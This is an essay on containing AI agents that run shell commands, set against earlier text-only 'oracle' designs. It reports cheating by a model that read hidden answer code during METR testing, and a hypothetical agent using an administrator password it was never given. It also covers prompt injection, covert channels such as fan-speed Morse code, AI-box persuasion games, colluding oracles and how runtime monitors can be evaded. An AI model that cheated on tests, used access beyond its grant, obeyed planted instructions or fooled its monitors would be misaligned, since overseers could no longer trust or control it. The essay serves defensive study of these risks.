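# Containing AI agents that run shell commands, compared with AI systems that only answer questions

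## A system that answers and a system that acts

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and change, so that a failure does only limited damage. How hard this is depends greatly on what people let the system do. Early proposals for confining a dangerous AI described an isolated system, which many writers call an oracle, whose only permitted output is a text answer that a person reads. They assumed, among other things, that the system could affect the world only through text on a screen. Many AI systems that software developers now use run commands on real computers, and the commands take effect immediately, often before anyone has read them.

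### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or visit a website. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model a prompt with the task and a list of available actions. The model's reply contains a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The program extracts the command, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a command, or when the run reaches a limit on time or text.

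Engineers call the surrounding program a harness or a scaffold. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the harness without changing the model. They describe an agent that must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change for review. The harness supplies project notes from earlier sessions, puts the steps in order, checks the outputs and handles failures.

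The same model can be used in a text-only system or run as an agent. Containment planning therefore cannot rely on studying the model alone, because the damage it could do also depends on what the harness connects it to.

Coding agents usually get a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. With a shell, an agent can read and delete files, start programs, install software and often contact other machines, within the permissions of the account it runs under. An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its actions and their results in one run.

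### One question, two designs

In this invented example, a small online shop has a program that reads the morning's orders from a spreadsheet, stores them one by one in a database and, once they are all stored, e-mails each customer a confirmation. One morning the program crashes, and the shop's developer asks an AI system why.

With a text-only box, the developer pastes in the code and the error message. The system returns one answer: an order from Hong Kong has no postcode, and line 88 fails when that cell is empty. It suggests changing two lines. The developer then decides whether to believe it. The answer could be wrong or harmful to follow, but so far it has changed only the developer's thinking outside the box.

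With an agent, the developer types the same question and goes to get coffee. The agent runs 60 commands.

| Commands | What the agent does | What changes in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Lists the folder; reads the code, the settings and the error log | Nothing on the shop's computer, though the text of the files travels to the model's provider if the model runs there |
| 15 | Runs the program to reproduce the crash | Change 1: the first 11 orders, which the morning's run had already stored before it crashed, go into the database a second time |
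| 16–27 | Looks up the error message on the web and reads some forum pages | Nothing in the shop; outside websites receive the searches |
| 28 | Installs a newer version of the package that reads spreadsheets | Change 2: strangers' code arrives from the internet and may run during installation; other programs that use the package get the new version too |
| 29–36 | Edits the program | Change 3: the shop's code is different |
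| 37–40 | Edits the settings to produce a more detailed log | Change 4: from now on the log collects customers' addresses |
| 41 | Deletes a folder of temporary files to get a clean test | Change 5: the files are gone |
| 42–57 | Tests small parts of the program and reads the results | Nothing that lasts |
| 58 | Runs the whole program again, and it works | Change 6: all 40 orders go into the database, 11 of them for the third time, and 40 customers get an e-mail |
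| 59 | Writes a note about the project for later sessions | Change 7: the next run will start from this note |
| 60 | Lists the files it has edited | Nothing |

The agent's final message then gives the developer the same diagnosis as the box and adds that the program now works. Both statements are true, but by the time the developer reads them, seven things have changed. Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others. The developer can restore the old code from a backup, but nobody can take back the 40 e-mails.

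Commands 15 and 58 are also the same command, "run the program". At command 15 the program stores 11 orders and stops, but because of the edits in between, it writes to 40 strangers at command 58. A person who saw only the text of command 58 would have little reason to object to it. To predict that the program would write to strangers, they would need to know the earlier part of the trajectory and something about the shop.

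### Walls around the agent

The developer could have run the agent in a sandbox instead of on the shop's real computer. A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. One common kind is the container, which shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices). Another is the virtual machine, which has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a layer of software called the hypervisor. Containers generally start faster, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let code in a container reach the host, while code in a virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor.

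A sandbox holding a copy of the shop's program and data, with no network connection, would have kept all seven changes from reaching the real shop. But the agent would have repaired only the copy, leaving the original broken, and it could not have looked anything up or installed the package. So developers share a real folder with the sandbox or let it use the network. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that a coding agent without access to the user's files, shell and network is of limited use, and that the engineering problem is to grant that access safely.

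Egress and credentials are two kinds of opening in a sandbox. Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. Installing a package and sending e-mail both require it, so a developer who opens the whole network to install the package also lets the e-mails out. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. The shop's settings file contains its mail server password, and once the agent reads that file, somewhere in its first 14 commands, the password becomes part of the text that the model works from. Anthropic's engineers prefer to keep credentials out of the sandbox so that nobody can extract them from it, whoever or whatever is at fault.

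### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by where the trouble starts.

Harm can start with the user, who may be malicious or only careless. Anthropic's examples include a user who asks an agent to get around an annoying check, one who has it run a destructive command they don't understand, and one who intends harm. In the crash example, the developer carelessly put the question to an agent working in the live shop's folder, where running the program sends messages to customers.

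The model itself can misbehave, by which Anthropic means that the agent takes a harmful action no one asked for. Using a more capable model does not remove this risk. It misreads situations and makes obvious mistakes less often than a weaker one, but it is also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Suppose the shop's database had refused the agent's connection, and the agent had got the program to run by using an administrator's password it found in another folder. The developer would never have agreed to that use of the password.

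An outsider can also attack the agent through the tools, files and web pages it uses. Some attacks are ordinary break-ins to the software that runs the agent. Others are prompt injections, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. One of the forum pages in the example might contain an instruction for AI systems to send the settings file to a certain address before trying any repair. The model receives the developer's request and the stranger's page as text in the same prompt, and it may act on either. Checking the tool that fetched the text does not solve this. Anthropic points out that an audited connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can still deliver a project description containing malicious instructions.

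All three can also affect a system that only answers questions. A user can ask it for something harmful, the model can give bad advice, and a developer can unknowingly paste in a page containing malicious instructions. In each case, the system's answer has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can cause harm before a person does anything.

Anthropic's engineers also divide the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which they call the blast radius. They write that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing with the models' abilities and access. They say that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine. Anthropic sells these products, so it has an interest in claiming that failures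 are getting rarer. Its claim that the possible damage is growing is easier to accept, because it doesn't obviously help sales.

### How long the runs have become

A run of sixty commands is modest. The best-known evidence on how much work people can now hand to an agent in one go comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

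METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains the calculation. METR has a suite of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. Success rates vary a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

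The horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) puts its horizon at roughly 16 hours. The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

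The estimates at the top of this range are uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR needs tasks a model fails at to find its limit, and the suite had begun to run out of such tasks for the best models. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, as Lee points out, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The lower estimates look more reliable. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks in January, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

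Cheating makes the numbers harder still to read. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model got hold of hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such runs. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so it is unlikely to be harsher on the company than the evidence required.)

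METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour warning applies to the earlier suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

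A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may well finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon, which leaves a supervisor less time to follow it. The supervisor also can't easily divide the work up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a long task.

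Several critics think the time horizons overstate what the models can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate shows nothing about reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. The chart gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80% success. Naam estimates that the equivalent on real work is around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figure upwards, and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, so the critics are probably right that the chart overstates what an agent can finish in an ordinary office.

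A low success rate doesn't make containment much less necessary, though, because an agent that fails at a four-hour task has still run its commands. If the agent in the shop had got the diagnosis wrong at command 14, it could still have installed the package, edited the code and deleted the folder, and the developer would have come back to the same changes and a program that crashed.

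## Early arguments for a text-only box and what they assumed

Computer scientists tried to confine untrustworthy programs long before anyone tried to confine an AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Operating systems could already stop a program from opening files without permission. Leaks were harder to deal with because the customer usually sees no sign of them, whereas wrong results are themselves evidence of a problem.

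Lampson listed ways a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner. If the program has a memory, it can save the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls it. It can write the data to a file for the owner to collect. It can also hide the data in something that serves another purpose, such as the customer's bill. Even a bill in a strictly limited format can carry a few bits, or tens of bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The program can also make the computer alternately busy and idle, so that another program on the same machine can read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information.

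Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, a rule that a confined program may not call any other program. He dismissed it as impractical because it would also have to ban requests to the operating system, since even harmless-looking ones can leak data. He proposed instead letting a confined program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer has to trust at least the operating system, so its developers must find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel takes too many resources, he suggested limiting how much data it can carry.

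### From a sealed world to an oracle

Lampson considered how a customer might lose a secret, while the philosopher David Chalmers considered what people might lose to an AI more intelligent than they are. In a 2009 talk, described in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed creating such systems inside simulated worlds and presented this as the safest route. The systems could do as they liked inside the simulation while people watched from outside.

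When he published the argument in 2010, Chalmers was more doubtful. He wrote that a simulation that leaks nothing is impossible or at least pointless, because people learn nothing from a system they cannot observe, and observing it lets information out. A system that understood human psychology could then behave in whatever way would get it released. He therefore also wanted to keep information about people from getting in, and advised builders not to talk to the systems and to remove any hints that someone had designed their world. He expected even these precautions to fail against a superintelligence, but thought they might give people some time to study weaker systems.

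An AI that nobody can communicate with is of little use for answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined the oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong continued the work and called oracles "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on the system. He still rated them strictly safer than general AIs.

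Other researchers worked on the box itself. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure confinement protocol, claiming only that it might delay the harm. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) set out requirements for containers in which to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Such a system should be tested before it is used, but it might be dangerous during the test. The requirements include control over the container's communication channels and what it stores between tests, isolation between tests, and a secure way to reset the container.

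*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three authors, compared progress on the two halves of the problem. It described as encouraging Yampolskiy's proposals for restricting communication so that even a superintelligent AI could not trick its operator. That praise needs some discounting because Yampolskiy was judging his own work. The paper reported that researchers had done essentially nothing on preventing an AI from hacking its way to the internet.

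### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will write that answer. The paper offers two designs meant to be safe and useful even so.

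The first to consider is the low-bandwidth oracle, in which people take the dangerous answer away:

1. People write a list of allowed answers, having made sure that none of them could lead to an escape. Alternatively, they estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones.
2. The oracle picks an answer from the list.
3. People act on the answer and watch what happens.
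4. The oracle receives a reward that depends on how good the answer turned out to be, and the episode ends.

Suppose the online shop's program has 1,024 lines, and the developer asks an oracle of this kind which line causes the crash. The oracle can reply only with a line number. That number might be wrong, but it is hard to see how the oracle could use it to talk the developer into anything.

The reward helps to define the question. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle must pick from a list L of companies the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank, the reward is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1). With ten companies, the best choice earns 1, the fourth best about 0.67 and the worst 0. For questions with no obvious right answer, people can base the reward on a comparison. To find out which research project deserves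 money, they could fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and reward the oracle for the difference in their results.

Some questions remain unsuitable because the oracle's answer can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, if the oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where giving the answer does not change which answer is best.

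The reward must also cover only one question at a time. An oracle that collected rewards over many questions might earn the most by giving answers that are each harmless but together get it released. Combining answers from several oracles can cause the same problem. In the paper's example, people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. In the shop, the first oracle would name a block of 32 lines and the second a line within that block.

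This is safe if the developer can check the block, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if nobody can check half an answer on its own, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads the whole message. Some pairs of answers from the list L may be unsafe together even if every answer on the list is safe alone.

### Ten bits and 96,000 bits

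An oracle that chooses from 1,024 listed answers conveys 10 bits per answer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An agent that runs 200 commands of 60 characters each writes 12,000 characters. At 8 bits per character, those commands carry up to 96,000 bits, as much as 9,600 of the oracle's answers.

Real commands carry less than this. A standard keyboard offers about 95 characters, which lowers the maximum to about 79,000 bits, and ordinary commands follow partly predictable patterns. But anyone planning for a system that might be hiding something also has to consider commands it could write but usually doesn't.

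The developer can read a list of 1,024 possible answers before the oracle starts and cross out any that look dangerous. Nobody can do that for every possible run of 96,000 bits, because the number of such runs has almost 29,000 digits. Checking each command separately is more practical, but it has the same problem as the two oracles, because individually safe commands can add up to a harmful sequence. Checking whole sequences also has limits.

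Counting bits also doesn't account for how they are used. If each of the oracle's 1,024 possible answers were connected to its own switch, and each switch started a machine, the oracle would still produce only 10 bits, but its answer would start a machine without a person acting on it. Similarly, the shop's agent needed only a few characters to run the program that e-mailed 40 customers.

### The counterfactual oracle

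Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design does not limit how much the oracle writes. Its safety depends on when the oracle can earn a reward.

1. People ask the oracle to predict something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its prediction.
3. With some small probability, say 1%, a random mechanism hides the prediction from everyone. The authors call this an erasure.
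4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down at once. Only then do people read the prediction.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system waits for the true value, compares it with the prediction and pays the reward.

The oracle could write a message persuasive enough to get itself released. In 99 cases out of 100, people read the message, but by then the oracle has shut down without a reward. In the remaining case, nobody reads it, and the automatic system scores it as a bad prediction. An honest prediction would score higher, so the oracle has no incentive to persuade anyone.

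The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the oracle gets the highest expected score by answering with the expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the answer 15 scores −25 on average and the answer 10 scores −50.

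Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a family of such rules from the formula g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) and g′ is its slope. Setting g(o) = o² gives F² − (F − o)². This differs from the squared-error rule only by F², which the oracle cannot influence when nobody reads its answer. Since the reward is zero outside erasures, the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the prediction.

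People do see most predictions, however, so the oracle may be accurate only in the rare cases when they don't. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, each company earns a fixed amount. When people see the prediction, it earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 and gets a prediction of 6 therefore earns 7.8. The network learned from the erasures, and its error fell to zero in them but not when people saw the prediction.

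An oracle rewarded for accuracy after its prediction is published would score better by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would be exactly right, but it would also have caused most of the profit. The counterfactual design removes the reward for such self-fulfilling predictions. However, the network had no means of persuading anyone, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a capable system would stay in its box.

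The automatic system must also be able to score the answer and resist manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people must try the treatment when an erasure occurs. They must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so people would not have to give up real answers.

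An agent with a shell does not fit the scheme. Shutting it down before anyone reads its output would be too late, because its commands would already have run.

### What the role-plays can show

Both oracle designs try to protect a person who might otherwise let the system out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, tested that danger with a game in which one person played the AI and tried to talk its way out, and another played the guard who could release it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, he ran five of these games with people who had approached him, and the guard had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin ran another 26 with people he had approached, with no time limit. The AI player got out in some games but not all. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these experiments informal and say the AI player succeeded surprisingly often.

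*AI-Box Experiment*, a short web history of the games, reports that the players agreed not to disclose how each one was won or lost, so outsiders know the results of Yudkowsky's games but not the arguments that produced them. They cannot tell whether a winning argument would have worked on a guard with a real system to protect, or whether it depended on the game. LessWrong Wiki lists one published log, from a game between two other players.

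If the reports are honest, the games show that some people who set out to keep the box closed can change their minds after a typed conversation with another human. This refutes the claim that a guard can simply refuse, but it does not show how often guards give in. Even a player who wins only 55% of games in the long run will win five in a row about one time in twenty. Volunteers may also differ from people whose job is to guard something, for example by being more curious about the arguments or more determined to prove that they can resist.

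Yampolskiy was harsher, calling Yudkowsky's experiments "unscientific" and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible, according to a LessWrong post titled *Roman V Yampolskiy paper*. The secrecy and small number of games support the first complaint. The second matters less for the narrow claim that a guard can give in, because a single honest game would establish that regardless of the organizer's aim.

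### Eight assumptions

The early authors imagined different boxes, but their arguments depend on many of the same conditions. In this table, "stated" means that at least one author gave the condition as an assumption or requirement. "Reconstructed" means that an argument depends on the condition, but none of the passages discussed here states it explicitly.

| Assumption | Basis in the early texts | Early doubts |
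|---|---|---|
| Single-channel: text shown to a person is the only way the system can affect the world | Stated. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an oracle by its "single output channel" | Lampson found channels in bills, file locks and the load on a computer |
| Review-first: a person reads every output before it has any effect | Reconstructed. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, an answer does harm only through the people who read it | Chalmers and Armstrong doubted that reading was safe, but not that it came first |
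| Small-output: outputs are few and short enough to examine closely | Stated, for the low-bandwidth oracle only | Babcock and colleagues thought multiple-choice answers would severely hamper a system's usefulness |
| No-memory: nothing the system writes is carried from one session to the next | Stated. Lampson requires a confined program to be "memoryless" | Little doubt; Lampson thought most systems of his day could enforce it easily |
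| No-contact: separate copies or runs of the system cannot communicate | Stated. Babcock and colleagues require each test to be isolated from the others | Armstrong and O'Rourke showed that two oracles could collude through the person reading their answers |
| Sound-walls: the system cannot alter or break the box it runs in | Stated. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect boxing for the sake of argument | Babcock and colleagues pointed to flaws in sandboxes and virtual machines |
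| Self-sufficiency: the system is useful without reaching anything outside the box | Reconstructed. The oracle designs supply a question and a reward, but no way to look anything up or try anything out | Lampson called total isolation impractical; Chalmers thought many benefits might require access to the world |
| Clean-reset: the system can be stopped and restored with no effects left behind | Partly reconstructed. Babcock and colleagues require a secure reset, but the absence of effects outside the box is an inference | Chalmers objected to switching off systems that might be conscious |

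The review-first assumption was probably too obvious to write down. It follows from the single-channel assumption, because text on a screen does nothing until somebody reads it. Much of the clean-reset assumption follows too. If only answers leave the box, then once the system is stopped, there is nothing outside to repair except what people have done with those answers. If the single-channel assumption fails, these two assumptions are therefore weaker as well.

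The no-memory assumption is different from the one-question reward in the low-bandwidth design, though the two are easy to confuse. Lampson wanted a program that could not store anything between calls, while Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted an oracle whose goals gave it nothing to gain from later questions. Such an oracle might still leave notes for the next session, and another system with longer-term goals could use them.

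The assumption these authors trusted least was that the box would not leak. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box only to show that the AI inside could still be dangerous. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay on the philosophy site IAI, Yampolskiy describes an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code, which would require no software flaw. Recent breaches of AI test environments have involved more ordinary containment failures.

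Chalmers's objection to switching systems off is moral. If the systems in a simulation were conscious, he wrote, ending the simulation would be a form of genocide. He suggested running it more slowly instead. The owners of a box may therefore have a working off switch but believe they have no right to use it.

### Would people keep a useful system in the box?

Even if all eight assumptions could be made true, people would still have to want a system that only answers questions. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they mostly would not. By tool AIs he means systems that inform people and leave the acting to them. He argues that an agent is worth more to its owner because it does not have to wait for a person to read each answer and carry it out. It can also become better at the task because it can choose what to examine and what to try next, and learn from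 the results. He therefore expects companies that keep their systems in a box to lose to competitors that don't.

The crash in the shop's program illustrates both points. The text-only system had to infer the cause from what the developer pasted in. If line 88 had not been the cause, the system would have had no evidence of its mistake unless the developer reported back. The agent could run the program, check whether it still crashed and try something else while the developer was away.

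Some defenders of boxing can accept all this, because they never meant the box to be permanent. Babcock and colleagues wanted it for tests before release. In his essay for IAI, Yampolskiy calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a lasting solution. He has since become more pessimistic, arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled (Yampolskiy, 2022). Turchin (2021) treats confinement as one of several measures, in levels of defense modeled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. These are good reasons to build boxes, but the system would still do its useful work later, outside the box, as Gwern expects.

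Another dispute is over how different oracles and agents are. The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes the argument that answering well already requires a process that selects a correct belief from many incorrect ones, and that such a process is an optimizer with a goal. On this view, the box contains something rather like an agent from the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke address this by modeling the oracle as a reward-maximizer with an incentive to escape and trying to make it safe anyway. Their designs still depend on people continuing to use it as an oracle, and Gwern argues that people won't.

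In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task, and that people could get the benefits without building one general agent with long-term goals of its own. This is a good reply to the idea that AI needs such goals to be useful, but it helps less with containment in the ordinary sense. The agent in the shop changed seven things even though its one bounded task was to explain a crash.

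So far, software development has gone largely as Gwern predicted, and developers routinely give coding agents files, a shell and often network access. But the argument from usefulness supports only the access that makes an agent more useful, which can be much less than everything the computer can reach. To repair the shop's program, the agent needed the code, some sample orders and perhaps one package from the internet, but not the mail server.

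## What theory says about checking a long run step by step

Even an agent with little access uses that access many times in one run. A person, a set of rules or another AI model can check each command before it runs, but small error rates add up over a long run. Some harm also comes from the order of the commands, even when each would pass on its own.

### Small errors over many steps

Let p be the chance that a step is harmful and the checker misses it. If an agent attempts something harmful at one step in 200, and the checker misses a fifth of those attempts, p is 0.1%. The chance that n steps include no undetected harmful action is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table also gives the number of false alarms if the checker wrongly objects to 1% of steps.

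| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one undetected harmful action (p = 0.1%) | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 200 | 18% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 20 |

An oracle that answers one question and shuts down stays in the top row. The developer would need a p of about one in 200,000 to get the same 0.1% for a run of 200 steps.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a miss at one step doesn't change the chance of a miss at another. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes bad runs rarer but much worse for the same average miss rate. A checker that misreads one database command will probably misread others like it. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 contain no undetected harm, while in the remaining run a harmful action gets through at 10% of steps. The average is still 0.1% a step. The chance that a 200-step run contains at least one undetected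 harmful action falls from 18% to about 1%, but the bad run contains about 20 of them.

Correlation between errors cannot push the risk far above 18% in this case, because the chance of at least one error is never more than n × p, which is 20% for 200 steps. A more serious worry is that p may rise during the run. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may make more risky attempts than one that never met an obstacle. If so, a rate measured on short, easy runs would be too low for long ones.

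The average number of false alarms is the same whether or not the checker's errors are independent across steps. In the 200-step example, the agent makes an average of one harmful attempt per run. The checker catches an average of 0.8 harmful attempts per run and raises two false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms are false. If a person had to decide at every alarm, they would mostly be reviewing harmless commands. The developer can make the checker less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more harmful commands.

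### Harm in the sequence

A checker that judges every command correctly can still pass a harmful run. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) that an agent can read a secret at one step and send it out at a later one, even though the rules permit both steps. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues give other examples in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A bank transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee's details, and a deletion may be dangerous because nobody approved it. Experiments have found that harm deliberately spread over many innocuous steps is harder to detect than harm in a single step.

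The natural remedy is a monitor that remembers the trajectory so far. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what such a monitor can and cannot enforce. His monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program just before it would break a policy. It knows nothing about future steps or about what the program might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

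1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once the beginning of a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property. Informally, it requires that some bad thing never happens. Here are six policies that the online shop's developer might want:

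| Policy for the shop's agent | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never write to the order database | Yes | The monitor can stop the run just before the first write |
| Never send anything after reading the settings file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember that the agent read the file |
| Restore every deleted file eventually | No | However long a file has been missing, the agent could still restore it |
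| Restore every deleted file within ten steps | Yes, but only formally | The monitor can stop the run before the eleventh step, which leaves the file missing |
| Restore every deleted file within ten minutes | No | The monitor can stop the agent but not the clock |
| Reveal nothing about customers to outsiders | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have done with different customers |

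The restoration policies show the limits of a monitor that can only stop things. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else, but it cannot make the seller deliver the service. Stopping an agent can also do damage. The shop's trouble began when a program stopped with 11 of its 40 orders in the database.

Some recent monitors for agents do more than stop the run. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), adds each proposed tool call to the trajectory and checks whether it still obeys the developer's rules about order, such as a rule that the agent must verify a user's identity before opening an account. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C gives the model feedback so that the model can propose something else. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that allows a call only if the agent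 could still complete the whole run within the rules, and that prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while work remains. This comes closer to enforcing "restore every deleted file", although the agent may still never restore them all.

A monitor's memory helps only if the run contains the relevant history. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or paying money. The rules flagged 72% of 483 harmful sequences in one collection and 70% of the successful attacks in another, AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel and banking work. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29%.

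AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged risky kinds of action wherever they appeared. In the banking tasks, it flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for automatically blocking actions. The rules also often gave no early warning. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call 52% of the time, only at that call 18% of the time, and never in the remaining 30%.

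### A monitor with two states

The policy "never send anything after reading a secret file" needs very little memory. Schneider uses a version of it to introduce his method:

| State of the monitor | The agent reads a secret file | The agent sends something | The agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read yet | Allow, and switch to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

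Suppose the shop's developer marks the settings file, which holds the mail server password, as secret. The agent reads the file early in the run, and the monitor blocks every send from then on. If the agent later came across an instruction to send the password to a stranger, it could not do so. The monitor would also block the 40 e-mails at command 58, but only by coincidence, since none of them contained the password.

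It would also block useful work, namely the web searches at commands 16 to 27 and the package installation at command 28. The agent had a good reason for both, and neither had to include anything secret. An agent could avoid the problem by searching and installing before it opened the settings file, but debugging seldom follows a fixed order, and the agent might need to search again after the next error.

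The monitor also depends on how the developer defines sending. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the policy fails unless the definition covers them all. This is hard to achieve when the agent has a shell, because it can start any program its account may run. The monitor must also be isolated from the agent. If the agent could edit the monitor's memory as it edited the shop's settings, it could switch the monitor back to its earlier state.

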